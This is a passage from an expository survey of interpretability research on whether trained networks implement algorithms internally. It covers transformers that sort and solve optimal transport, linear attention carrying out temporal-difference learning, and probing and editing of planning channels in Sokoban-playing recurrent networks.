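In the first of two experiments, Daneshmand took the weights directly from the construction, without training. After 2,000 layers, the network turned the list (0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0) into (0.018, 0.24, 0.50, 0.73). The same weights sorted a shuffled list of the eight multiples of 0.125 from 0 to 0.875, with no entry off by more than 0.035. These results confirm that the construction works at a depth where the bound is useless.

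In the second experiment, a 20-layer network started from random weights and trained on 500 lists of seven numbers to minimise the squared difference between the output column and the sorted list. Daneshmand switched off the feed-forward blocks and fixed the scale of each layer's correction at 1/20, but did not otherwise impose the construction. The attention maps grew closer to the correct matching from layer 5 to layer 20, and also came close to it for lists of eight and nine numbers.

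A comparison network received only the x's, the y's and an output column. After the same training, its last attention map approximated the correct matching much less well. Daneshmand concludes that the extra columns give the network memory for the prices and the statistics that the gradient needs. The effects of these two can't be separated here, because the comparison network lacked the squared lengths, the constants, the memory columns and the extra row all at once. Without the squared lengths, a layer acting on the original inputs cannot score pairs by their distance. Removing only the columns for u and v would better test whether the network uses them as memory.

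The data are a more serious problem. In the 2024 paper, the x's are always a random permutation of 1/n, 2/n, …, 1, and yᵢ = i/n. The sorted list is therefore identical to the list of y's in the prompt, so a network could get every answer right by copying the y's. The sharpening attention maps suggest that the trained network did match x's to y's, but it could do so without computing the dual variables u and v, because each x has exactly one y at distance zero. With u and v at zero and λ = 0.005, softmax over the distances already puts about 97% of the weight on the matching y in a list of seven.

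Prices matter when a point's nearest partner is the wrong one. If the x's in the worked example were 0.9 and 0.6, both would be closer to 1 than to 0, and only the column prices could lead to 0.6 being matched with 0. The 2026 paper describes its training data differently, as drawn from a standard distribution in research on in-context learning. Daneshmand again trained on seven points and found good approximations on nine. If the two sets of points are drawn independently, copying and nearest-neighbour matching both fail, which makes this the stronger experiment.

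### What the attention maps can show

Daneshmand takes the gradual approach to the right matching as a sign that the trained network solves transport iteratively, much as gradient descent on L would. The paper finds a similar pattern in language models that translate. But every correct method ends at the same matching, so only the maps before the last one could show which method the network uses.

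Sinkhorn's iteration would produce very similar maps. When a row sum exceeds 1/n by a small amount δ, Sinkhorn lowers uᵢ by about λnδ, and Daneshmand's layer lowers it by about γnδ/(n + 1). These corrections are equal when γ = λ(n + 1), and the remaining difference is that Sinkhorn alternates between rows and columns. Nearest-neighbour matching could also produce the pattern on the 2024 data. Each layer has its own trained weights, so later layers could multiply the distances by a larger factor, and the maps would sharpen with depth even though no layer builds on the previous one.

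Better evidence would require examining the prices u and v. The construction predicts which columns hold them, so one could compare the contents of those columns after each layer with the iterates of gradient descent. One could also raise vⱼ in the middle of a run. This should draw weight towards yⱼ in every row of the next layer's map, and later layers should gradually undo the change. A network that matches nearest neighbours would not react this way.

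Daneshmand reports neither test, nor a comparison of the trained and hand-written weights like von Oswald and colleagues' for regression. No later work seems to have supplied them. Only the first of the three claims about a solver, that suitable weights exist, has been proved here. Daneshmand suggests future research on whether those weights minimise the training loss. According to one version of the 2026 abstract, the sorting mechanism "fundamentally differs from discrete sorting algorithms", which is true of the network set by hand but unproven for the trained one.

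### Later tests on trained networks

Two papers from late 2026 examine networks trained on sorting and on transport, and neither finds dual variables in them. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with two layers and one attention head per layer. The networks read 16 different integers and output them one at a time from smallest to largest, so sorting becomes a repeated search for the next larger number. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) describes the same kind of search in a one-layer network, where each number attends mainly to numbers slightly larger than itself.

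The two-layer networks all reached perfect accuracy on lists of 16, in two different ways. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, accuracy either stayed at 100% or dropped to about zero, depending on the random starting weights. In the networks that stayed accurate, the first layer attends to several numbers just above the current one, and the rest of the network picks the right one. In the others, the first layer finds a rough upper limit for the next number, and the second searches between the current number and that limit. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a larger number, the second layer also attended to larger numbers, though usually none above the one they had forced.

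Only the networks that use both layers also sort much longer lists. Longer lists drawn from the same range have smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers, and the networks that rely on one layer fail on small gaps, even in short lists of consecutive integers. Small changes to the scale of the initial weights determine whether a network uses both layers. When the scale was the same in both layers, 26 of 100 networks used both. Making the second layer's initial weights 30% larger raised this to all 100, and making the first layer's 20% larger lowered it to zero.

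These networks receive integers as separate symbols and give their answers one by one, so they do not directly test Daneshmand's network, which receives numerical values and sorts the whole list at once. But they show that a network can attend to the right number and sort lists longer than those in training without solving a dual problem, so the same behaviour in Daneshmand's network is weaker evidence that it solves one. The method can also change with the starting weights, so identifying it in one trained network would not establish which method another uses.

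In *Learning Optimal Transport Plans Via Autoregressive Token Regression*, Jaen Marquez, Chytas and Singh (2026) train a much larger network with 158 million parameters on five million transport problems with known solutions. The network outputs the matrix P row by row, giving only the nonzero entries. On new problems of the same kind, the row and column sums were typically off by about 0.1% of the total, although nothing in the architecture forces them to be correct.

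The researchers then looked for each column's remaining capacity, which is the required sum minus what earlier rows have used. A linear probe on the last layer explained 71% of the variation in this capacity (R² = 0.71). When the researchers altered the earlier rows so that a column was already full, the network sent the weight elsewhere in 99% of cases. This is causal evidence that the network uses the capacities, but it did not have to compute them, because the encoder receives the updated values as part of its input before every row.

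Remaining capacity is also weak evidence of whether a network works with the plan itself or with prices. It is the column gap with its sign reversed, so a solver that fills in P row by row has to track it, and gradient descent on the dual uses it to update v. Distinguishing the two would require a probe for the accumulated prices, which Jaen Marquez and colleagues did not report.

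## Estimating future reward: temporal-difference learning

The solvers so far minimise a fixed function, either the squared error (in regression and matrix completion) or the dual objective (in transport). Reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards that arrive over time, relies on temporal-difference (TD) learning, an iterative method that in general does not minimise any such function. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found that small linear attention networks trained to predict future reward end up with weights that carry out TD learning.

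### States, rewards and values

An environment is in some state s, gives a reward R and moves to a next state s′, possibly at random. Usually an agent's actions affect both the reward and the next state. Policy evaluation takes the agent's way of acting (its policy) as given and asks how much reward will follow from each state. The answer is the value function

v(s) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …],

where the discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Everything after the first reward adds up to γ times the value of the next state, so

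v(s) = E[R + γ v(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation. When the transition probabilities are known, it is a system of linear equations, one for each state. TD learning does not need these probabilities. The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents TD learning as a way to find the equation's fixed point from samples.

Let φ(s) be a vector of features describing the state, and let w·φ(s) be the current estimate of its value. After a transition from s to s′ with reward R, the TD error is

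δ = R + γ w·φ(s′) − w·φ(s),

and the update is

w ← w + η δ φ(s).

Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for s towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for s′. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping, and it means the target may be wrong. The Monte Carlo method avoids this by waiting until all the later rewards have been received and using their actual discounted sum.

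### Why TD is not gradient descent

The update looks like a gradient step on ½δ², but it leaves something out. Changing w also changes the estimate for s′, and TD ignores this. Including it gives the residual gradient method, which Leemon Baird proposed in 1995:

w ← w + η δ (φ(s) − γφ(s′)).

TD is not gradient descent on any other loss either. Suppose state A leads to B, B to C, and C back to A, and each state has its own estimate. Raising the estimate for B raises the target for A, so it changes A's update. Raising the estimate for A changes C's update but not B's. If the updates were gradient descent on a loss, the effect of B's estimate on A's update would have to equal the effect of A's estimate on B's update, because second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation.

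A cycle of two states is easier to follow by hand. A leads to B with reward 1, B leads to A with reward 0, and γ = 0.5. The features are one-hot, meaning (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, so w simply lists the two estimates. The Bellman equation gives v(A) = 4/3 and v(B) = 2/3. (With only two states, each is the other's successor, so the symmetry happens to hold and TD does descend a quadratic function here. It still differs from residual gradient.) Averaging the updates over both transitions, with η = 1, gives:

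| Step | TD estimates (A, B) | Residual gradient estimates (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.125 | 0.563, −0.094 |
| 3 | 0.906, 0.25 | 0.664, −0.004 |
| Limit | 1.333, 0.667 | 1.333, 0.667 |

TD and residual gradient already differ at the first step. A's target starts above its estimate, and residual gradient closes part of this gap by lowering the estimate for B, which is the wrong direction. Residual gradient is also slower. The slowest-shrinking part of the error falls by 12.5% per step, compared with 25% under TD.

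Residual gradient has a further problem when the next state is random. The average squared TD error equals the square of the average TD error plus γ² times the variance of the next state's estimated value. Minimising it therefore favours estimates that give all possible next states similar values, even when their true values differ.

### TD learning written as attention

Wang and colleagues give the network one column per transition, with the discounted features of the next state below those of the current one. For the two-state cycle and a query about A, the prompt matrix is:

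| | A → B | B → A | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the state | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| γ × features of the next state | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the notation of the regression constructions, the weights are

Q = [ −ηI ηI 0 ; 0 0 0 ; 0 0 0 ]

and a P that is zero except for a 1 in the bottom right corner. A layer then changes the reward entry of column j by

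(η/n) Σᵢ δᵢ φᵢ·(γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ),

where δᵢ is the current reward entry of column i. One TD step over all the transitions changes w by (η/n) Σᵢ δᵢφᵢ, and the TD error of transition j therefore changes by exactly this amount. So the reward row starts out holding rewards and from then on holds TD errors, just as the label row in regression holds the unexplained part of each label. With γ = 0 the two constructions are the same.

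In the example, the two reward entries go from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.25) to (0.3125, 0.25). The query entry, which is the estimate for A with its sign flipped, goes from 0 to −0.5 to −0.75. Wang and colleagues' theorem extends this to any number of layers. It also allows any matrix in place of ηI, which gives TD with a preconditioner.

For residual gradient, only the second row of blocks in Q changes. It becomes [ ηI −ηI 0 ], so each source column contributes φᵢ − γφ′ᵢ instead of φᵢ. A linear attention network can therefore represent both methods equally easily, and we can tell from its weights which one it uses.

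One of the paper's two further constructions implements TD(λ), which passes each TD error back to states visited earlier, with a weight that shrinks by a constant factor per time step. TD is the case λ = 0, and λ = 1 amounts to Monte Carlo. The construction keeps the transformer weights used for TD and puts powers of λ into the mask M. Textbooks use powers of γλ, which the same mask can hold. Training does not adjust the mask, so the researcher would have to build this method in.

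Average-reward TD drops the discount and compares each reward with the average reward so far. It must track two quantities, so the construction adds a second attention head and an empty row in the prompt for storing results. Wang and colleagues leave open whether training would produce any of these variants.

### What training produces

The training problems were based on Boyan's chain, a standard test environment in which each state leads one or two places further along a line and the last state jumps back to a random one. Every problem kept this layout, with ten states, but had newly drawn transition probabilities, rewards and features. Each state had four random features, which is too few to represent most value functions exactly. The prompt held 30 transitions, and γ was 0.9.

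The network applied one linear attention layer three times. Every entry of P and Q could change, and no entry was fixed at zero. The training procedure was itself TD. If f is the network's output for one state and f′ its output for the next, the weights θ move by

α (R + γf′ − f) ∇f,

where ∇f is the derivative of f with respect to θ. This went on for 4,000 random problems, with a little over 300 updates on each.

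Over 30 runs, the weights converged to the TD construction. The bottom right entry of P grew while its other entries stayed near zero. In Q, the upper left block became a negative multiple of the identity, and the block beside it became a positive multiple. The second row of blocks, which would have to be nonzero to implement residual gradient, stayed near zero. These matrices determine everything the network computes, so with a match this close, probes or interventions would add little. The plots do not show the step size because Wang and colleagues divided each matrix by its largest entry.

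They remark that the outcome fits the field's experience that TD usually works better than residual gradient. The two-state example suggests a more specific reason, which is that three passes through the network are too few to converge, and TD gets closer to the right values in those passes.

It is less clear why the network did not also learn to transform its inputs. The looped regression networks of von Oswald and colleagues did, which made their later steps more effective. The temporal-difference networks could have learned to do the same, but the block of P that would transform the inputs stayed close to zero.

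With a single layer, training reached a different Q, without the block for next-state features. That block isn't needed because the value estimates start at zero, so the first TD step doesn't depend on the next state. The one-layer network therefore performs a single gradient step of ordinary regression from features to immediate rewards. This is TD only loosely, since the network has no estimates to bootstrap from.

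When the three layers had separate weights, the predictions again agreed closely with TD, but the weights matched TD closely only in the first layer. The block for next-state features weakened from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues speculate that the layers take on slightly different roles. A simpler explanation for the last layer is that the block has no effect on the output, because only the query's entry matters at that point and the query column has zeros in place of next-state features. The partial weakening in the middle layer remains unexplained.

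The TD weights also appeared, with some noise, in networks trained on CartPole, a simulation of a pole balancing on a moving cart. The researchers varied the masses, the pole's length and gravity, and gave the network 250 transitions per prompt. This tested more complicated dynamics, but the task was not realistic because the cart's left and right moves, the features and the rewards were all random.

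For softmax attention, they compared only behaviour. The network's predictions stayed close to TD's, but the derivatives with respect to the query did not, as expected, since TD's estimate is linear in the query and a softmax network's generally isn't. The derivatives agreed better when the true value function was linear in the features.

The TD weights did not emerge when all the training problems shared the same features or the same dynamics. Presumably the network can then store useful facts about them in its weights and has less need for a general method.

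Wang and colleagues also tried recurrent networks, which read the transitions one at a time. A linear recurrent network cannot run TD, because its output is a weighted sum of its inputs and TD has to multiply rewards by features. A nonlinear network with three layers became less accurate as the prompt grew longer, but it had only four hidden units per layer, which is very little room for tracking four weights and the data needed to update them. Larger recurrent networks have learned in context on other reinforcement learning problems since 2016.

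### How spontaneous this is

Researchers train networks to do reinforcement learning in context in two ways. One is supervised pretraining, in which the network imitates an existing algorithm. The best-known version is algorithm distillation, by Laskin and colleagues, who run a reinforcement learning algorithm on many tasks and record its whole learning history, from poor early performance to good later performance. A sequence model then learns to predict each action from everything before it, so it learns how the algorithm improves as well as how it acts. Lin and colleagues proved in 2023 that such imitation reproduces the algorithm that generated the data, and they constructed transformer weights that implement several exploration methods. Wang and colleagues consider those weights too complicated to be evidence of what training would produce.

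In reinforcement pretraining, the network only has to act or predict well. The experiments on Boyan's chain are of this kind, but their training signal was a TD error, so one could suspect that the network somehow picked up TD from the method used to train it.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by changing the training signal. They trained one group of networks with TD and another with Monte Carlo, where the target is the discounted sum of the next 200 rewards, with no estimate of the next state's value. Each network applied one layer 30 times and was trained on 20,000 problems. Both groups learned the TD weights, with similar small deviations from the construction. The bootstrapping inside the network therefore does not come from bootstrapping in the training signal.

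This is good evidence for emergence, with two reservations. First, both training signals favor accurate values, so the experiment shows only that the choice between these two ways of training for accuracy doesn't matter. Second, the prompt already contains much of the structure TD needs. It pairs each state's features with those of its successor, already multiplied by γ, and in these runs it listed every state once, with the exact average of its successors' features. A linear attention layer can only add up products of such entries. Training still had to produce TD rather than residual gradient or anything else the layer can express, but the prompt already specified which states to compare.

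### What the theory explains

For the question of why training ends at these weights, the 2024 paper offers a result about one-layer networks. It assumes that the features are independent of the dynamics and rewards, and that permuting them or flipping their signs does not change their distribution. Consider networks in which P has a single nonzero entry, in its bottom right corner, and Q has the form

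[ cI 0 0 ; c′I 0 0 ; 0 0 0 ].

Wang and colleagues prove that the average training update never moves the parameters out of this set. Because the features are symmetric, the update cannot favour any one of them, so the blocks stay proportional to the identity.

The result does not show that training brings the weights into the set. Besides TD, which corresponds to c′ = 0, the set contains the first step of residual gradient, with c′ = −c, and a network with all weights at zero, which always predicts zero. Because the result covers only one layer, it does not address bootstrapping, the defining feature of TD.

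The 2025 paper covers TD networks with many layers. It uses a prompt that lists all the states with one-hot features and exact transition probabilities, and it drops the division by n. Each layer then extends the prediction by one time step, so after L layers the estimate is the expected discounted sum of the next L rewards. The remaining error is at most γᴸ times the largest value of any state. With γ = 0.9, that factor is 0.73 for three layers and 0.04 for 30.

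Wang, Chandra and Zhang conclude that the TD weights are a global minimiser of the pretraining loss as the depth goes to infinity. The loss in question is the size of the average training update,

‖E[(R + γf′ − f) ∇f]‖,

and not the prediction error. Since a size cannot be negative, any weights at which the average update vanishes are global minimisers in this sense. For a network trained by gradient descent, the same condition would define a critical point, so the result is closer to that weaker kind of claim. The proof multiplies two bounds. The error factor shrinks like γᴸ, while ∇f grows at most like L², so the product goes to zero. At the 30 layers of the experiment, L²γᴸ is still about 38, so the bound has not yet begun to bite.

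The convergence of the predictions is the stronger argument, since no weights can do better than the true values. But every convergent solver reaches those values in the limit of infinite depth, presumably including residual gradient with small enough steps. Training may lead to TD because TD converges faster, and that difference disappears in the limit. The theorem also requires all layers to share their weights, and it fixes most entries of P and the last row and column of Q in advance.

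The sum over the next L rewards also determines how much of the prompt a network needs. In *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026) write the states' average rewards as a vector r and the estimated transition probabilities as a matrix P̂. The first L estimates of TD are sums of r, γP̂r, (γP̂)²r and so on. They prove that if a fixed linear map turns the network's columns into values, the smallest number of columns that reproduces all L estimates is the number of linearly independent vectors in this list. In one comparison with 2,000 transitions between 24 states, 12 columns were enough for 30 steps. With k columns, fewer than the minimum, the lowest achievable error falls roughly like γᵏ.

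### Softmax attention and chain of thought

Two papers from May 2026 extend the theory beyond stacks of linear attention. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, replace the inner products with softmax weights. Their network stores a value estimate for every visited state, and each layer updates it by

v(Sⱼ) ← v(Sⱼ) + Σₖ Kₖⱼ δₖ.

The weights Kₖⱼ are positive, sum to one over the transitions k, and are larger for transitions that start from a state resembling Sⱼ. Each state's value estimate is therefore updated using an average of the TD errors that gives more weight to similar states. To compute these errors, the network must move each state's estimate one column back, to the transition that led to that state. In the construction, a fixed shift added to the architecture by hand does this, rather than attention.

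The estimates converge under a demanding condition. For γ = 0.9, attention from each state must put more than 95% of its weight on visits to that same state. Different states then share almost no information, so the method is close to keeping a separate table entry for each. Even when this condition holds, the guaranteed improvement is below 5% per layer.

Xie and colleagues also prove that the average training update at these weights goes to zero as first the prompt length and then the depth go to infinity. The weights again have a sparse form fixed in advance, and the bound contains the term L(2 + γ)²ᴸ/n. With 15 layers and γ = 0.9, a prompt would need around 10¹⁵ transitions to make that term small.

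In their experiment, a three-pass network learned the right signs for reward, next value and current value, and its attention concentrated on matching states. This evidence is weaker than in the linear case. The researchers restricted some weights so that the network could not overwrite its inputs, and the matrices they show are averaged over five runs and come from the point in training when the match was best.

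The other paper, *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), studies a network with one linear attention layer that writes out its successive estimates of w, as the regression network of Huang, Wang and Lee did. With suitable weights, the network produces each new estimate by applying one TD update over the whole prompt. The error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor that only more data can lower. This floor falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of transitions.

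Xie and colleagues trained this network with a TD-based rule, whereas the regression network received a solver's successive vectors as targets. They used 5,000 variants of Boyan's chain, writing 16 steps each time, and left every weight free. The weights averaged over ten runs came close to the construction. Their theorem covers a much narrower case, in which three blocks of weights are free, nearly all the others are set to zero, and all the training data come from a single problem, which a network could solve without a general method.

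### From estimating values to choosing actions

All of these networks estimate values under a fixed policy. They do not choose actions or plan. Choosing moves, as networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban do, is a different problem.

If value estimates cover pairs of a state and an action, an agent can use them to choose the action with the highest estimate. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) shows that one linear attention layer can carry out SARSA, the TD update applied to such pairs. The layer returns an updated w. A rule outside the network uses w to pick actions, usually the one that has the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, and the resulting transitions form the next prompt.

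They also prove that training converges to the right weights, a result that is missing for plain TD. The proof assumes that the training problems are varied enough and that training starts close enough to the solution. But the network is trained to output the w that SARSA would compute, so this is supervised pretraining, and it cannot show that a network would learn SARSA without being given those targets.

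The same is true of *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026), which studies Q-learning. The target in Q-learning is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the best next action, whichever action the agent took, so it can learn a good policy from data collected with a poor one. Computing this target requires taking a maximum over actions, which linear attention cannot do exactly. In the paper's two-layer network, a softmax layer first averages over the possible next actions, giving most of the weight to those with high estimates, and a linear layer then performs the update.

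A temperature τ controls how close this average comes to a true maximum. Mo and colleagues trained only on the final update, and found that the first layer nevertheless learned to compare actions as the construction specifies. Lower temperatures bring the average closer to the maximum but require more training. In the random problems they analyse, the worst-case number of training steps grows like 1/τ⁵, so halving the temperature multiplies that number by 32.

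## Planning moves in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a network has to choose its own moves, and one bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable. Networks that learned the game from rewards alone are the best-studied case of apparent planning without a built-in planner. They are recurrent convolutional networks, not transformers, but like a looped transformer, they repeatedly apply the same weights to an internal state.

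### The game and the network

The player in Sokoban walks around a walled grid and must push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free, but the player can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good. Other mistakes are harder to see, such as pushing a box onto the nearest target, which may block the only corridor to another box. On boards of unlimited size the game is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast method that solves every puzzle.

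In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on 900,000 generated puzzles, each with four boxes and an 8 × 8 playing area. For a medium-difficulty set, they kept only new puzzles that an earlier network had failed to solve in ten attempts. The training was model-free, so the network had no simulator for trying out moves. It was also given no solutions, and learned from rewards for placing boxes and finishing puzzles and a small penalty for every move.

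The Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC) architecture stores its memory as grids with the same layout as the board. In the version that later researchers examined, each layer has 32 of these grids, called channels, so it stores 32 numbers for every square. To update a square, a layer combines the values on that square and its eight neighbours using a small table of weights, called a kernel, which is the same everywhere on the board. Gates then control how much of the result enters the memory.

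DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick, so the network makes nine updates between an observation and the resulting move, and its memory carries over to the next move. Information mostly spreads one square per update, although a summary of the whole board also feeds into each tick. This design suits methods that spread local information step by step, but it does not specify which one to use.

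After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new puzzles of ordinary difficulty. A large residual network without recurrence solved 96%. A value iteration network, which has a textbook planning method built into its layers, solved 56%.

### More computation before the first move

Guez and colleagues looked for behaviour that one would expect of a planner, such as making good use of extra time, without looking inside the network. At the start of a puzzle, they replaced up to ten of the trained network's moves with actions that did nothing. The board stayed the same, so the network gained ticks but no new information. The success rate on medium puzzles rose by about 5%. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve.

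Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six idle steps. They found that the extra steps helped because, in the puzzles the network solved only with them, it otherwise put the first box on a target about four moves too early.

Their network also gained computing time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every move carries a penalty. Most of these circles began within the first five moves, and forcing six idle steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the network afterward took the same route as before for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of puzzles. The walking therefore seems to matter much less than the computation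 that happens during it.

This is good evidence that the network improves something over successive ticks, but it does not show that the network is improving a plan, because a set of learned heuristics might also need several ticks to settle.

### Reading plans from the memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes to look for plans in another DRC(3,3). For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and a second predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that the event would never happen. The smallest probes had 160 parameters and took only the 32 numbers stored at the square as input, so they had little capacity to compute a route themselves.

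The researchers scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of actual cases found, and is 1 for perfect predictions. For the player's four directions, probes on the last layer scored between 0.80 and 0.84, while probes on the raw contents of the same square scored between 0 and 0.23. When both kinds of probe were also given the eight neighbouring squares, their scores rose to about 0.87 and 0.35. The network's memory therefore contains information about future moves that a linear probe cannot get from the nearby board.

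The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over successive ticks, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often in several places at once. In one example, two routes led to the same target until one switched to a different target. Routes also appeared on boards without a player, so the process seems to start from the boxes and targets.

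A test with corridors links these routes to the benefit of extra time. Each corridor has a box and a target next to each other at the entrance, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns a reward but blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of these puzzles, the network needed no idle steps for corridors of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14. Each idle step of three ticks thus let it handle corridors about four squares longer. In the longest corridors, the decoded route grew backwards from the far end, and the first move changed once the route reached the entrance. A method that extends a path at a steady rate would produce this pattern.

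Planning can also continue while the player moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies similar probes to related networks of different depths. A four-layer network started with a more complete plan than a two-layer one, but the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves and solved nearly as many puzzles.

### Changing the plans

Bush and colleagues edited these routes to test whether the network uses them. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which a box could take a short or a long way to its target. Without edits, the network took the short way. A probe has one vector of weights for each answer, and adding an answer's vector to the memory at a square makes that answer more likely there. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short way and a direction vector at the start of the long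 way. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the whole puzzle by the long way.

| Edited layer | Player's route | Same, random vectors | Box's route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar length often worked too, though much less often, and the results varied widely from one vector to another. They may have worked because any disturbance on the short route can make the network avoid it. Removing the "never" marks lowered the success rate far more for the player's routes than for boxes.

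Edits could also improve play. The network solved none of a set of 200 puzzles with corridors unaided, but a suitable arrow at the corridor entrance made it solve some of them without idle steps. The edit apparently supplied the part of the route that extra ticks would otherwise have added.

These puzzles were simple and hand-made. Taufeeque and colleagues used harder standard puzzles for their 2024 tests. They changed the memory only as much as needed to raise a probe's score to a set level. Editing the predicted box direction changed the next action as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82% when they counted an edit as successful if any alternative direction worked, excluding pushes that would obviously trap the box. For the player's direction, the figures were only 7% and 21%, even though that probe predicted well. The plan that controls the network therefore seems to consist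 mainly of box movements.

### How the paths grow

In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain how the network builds these plans. They inspected all 96 channels of a DRC(3,3) and found that they could read many of them without a probe. For example, a "box right" channel is active on the squares from which the player will push a box to the right. They labelled 59 of the channels as path channels, which represent movements of boxes, the player, or both.

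Directly editing the player's channels changed the next action in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the earlier probe. The researchers suggest that the probe had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. They then erased the information that path channels had carried over from the previous move, which lowered the success rate by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 11%. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the rate by 41%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

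The kernels between these channels extend the paths. Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 7. The player has to push right from squares 1 to 6. The first kernels respond to the box and the target and activate both ends of this path. One extension kernel then copies activity in the "right" channel one square to the right, because that is where the pushed box ends up. Another copies it one square to the left, because the box must come from there. In an idealised version, the path is complete after two updates:

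| Update | Active squares in the "right" channel |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 6 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 5, 6 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

Weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn a corner when it cannot continue straight.

Walls produce negative activity. The extension kernels spread negative values just as they spread positive ones, so a path that runs into a wall fades backwards from its end, and another path can take its place. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues found moments when activity on a square had dropped by more than half next to a square with negative activity, and made the negative value positive. This prevented the drop in 85% of cases in channels for distant moves and 49% in channels for the next ten or so moves. In the channels for nearer moves, negative values also serve other purposes.

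The network chooses between paths through channels for different directions, which suppress each other on the same square until a small lead grows and only one direction remains. On a board with two equally good routes, removing the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. The channels for distant moves are not part of this mutual suppression, so the network can store a second push from the same square for later.

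The account also led to a successful prediction about larger boards. In long paths, the activity fades before the two ends meet, presumably because the kernels only had to be strong enough for the small training boards. After the final part of the network, which picks the move, was replaced, the network could solve zigzag puzzles up to 15 × 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 extended this to 25 × 25. Much larger factors made the activity chaotic.

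### Differences from textbook search

Bush and colleagues describe the method as parallel bidirectional search. A textbook bidirectional search also works from both ends until the two searches meet, but it searches through complete positions. On an empty 8 × 8 area, four boxes and a player can be arranged in about 38 million ways. The path channels hold only directions for individual squares. The method resembles finding a route for each box and repairing conflicts afterwards, which takes much less computation but does not guarantee a solution.

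The network also differs from value iteration, the standard method for computing the best achievable reward from every state. Value iteration repeats

v(s) ← maxₐ [R + γ v(s′)],

where the maximum is over the possible moves a. Path channels look similar, since they hold one number per direction on each square and spread information from neighbour to neighbour. But in value iteration a longer route to the same goal has a lower value, because of the penalty for each move. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such decrease with path length in the channels. The network usually picks the shorter path only because that path connects first.

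They confirmed this by starting the memory with two partly drawn paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path, which reached the target with stronger activity. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one.

Whether this counts as search depends on what evaluating a plan means. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. A probe for such values had failed, and the benefit of extra steps did not correlate with the number of positions that A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The 2025 paper finds competing paths and a mechanism that selects one, and calls the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself pursues a goal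 by internal optimisation. The evidence that the network extends and prunes paths is strong, but the evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because the selection depends on which path is stronger at that moment and only indirectly on how good the path is.

Some of the network's behaviour does not match any systematic search. When Bush and colleagues removed a wall in the middle of a puzzle, opening a shorter route, the network ignored the new route in two of five examples. They suspect it treats some routes as finished.

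### Transformers that find paths in graphs

Transformers can extend paths much faster, because attention connects any two items directly. Ye and colleagues trained transformers to predict which nodes of a graph are connected. If A is a matrix with a 1 for every pair of neighbours and on the diagonal, an entry of Aᵏ is positive exactly when its two nodes are at most k steps apart. Each layer of their simplified transformer multiplies three copies of its input, as in linear attention, so one layer can compute A³ and the next A⁹. With L layers, the network can connect nodes up to 3ᴸ steps apart, and the researchers prove that no nonnegative weights can do better.

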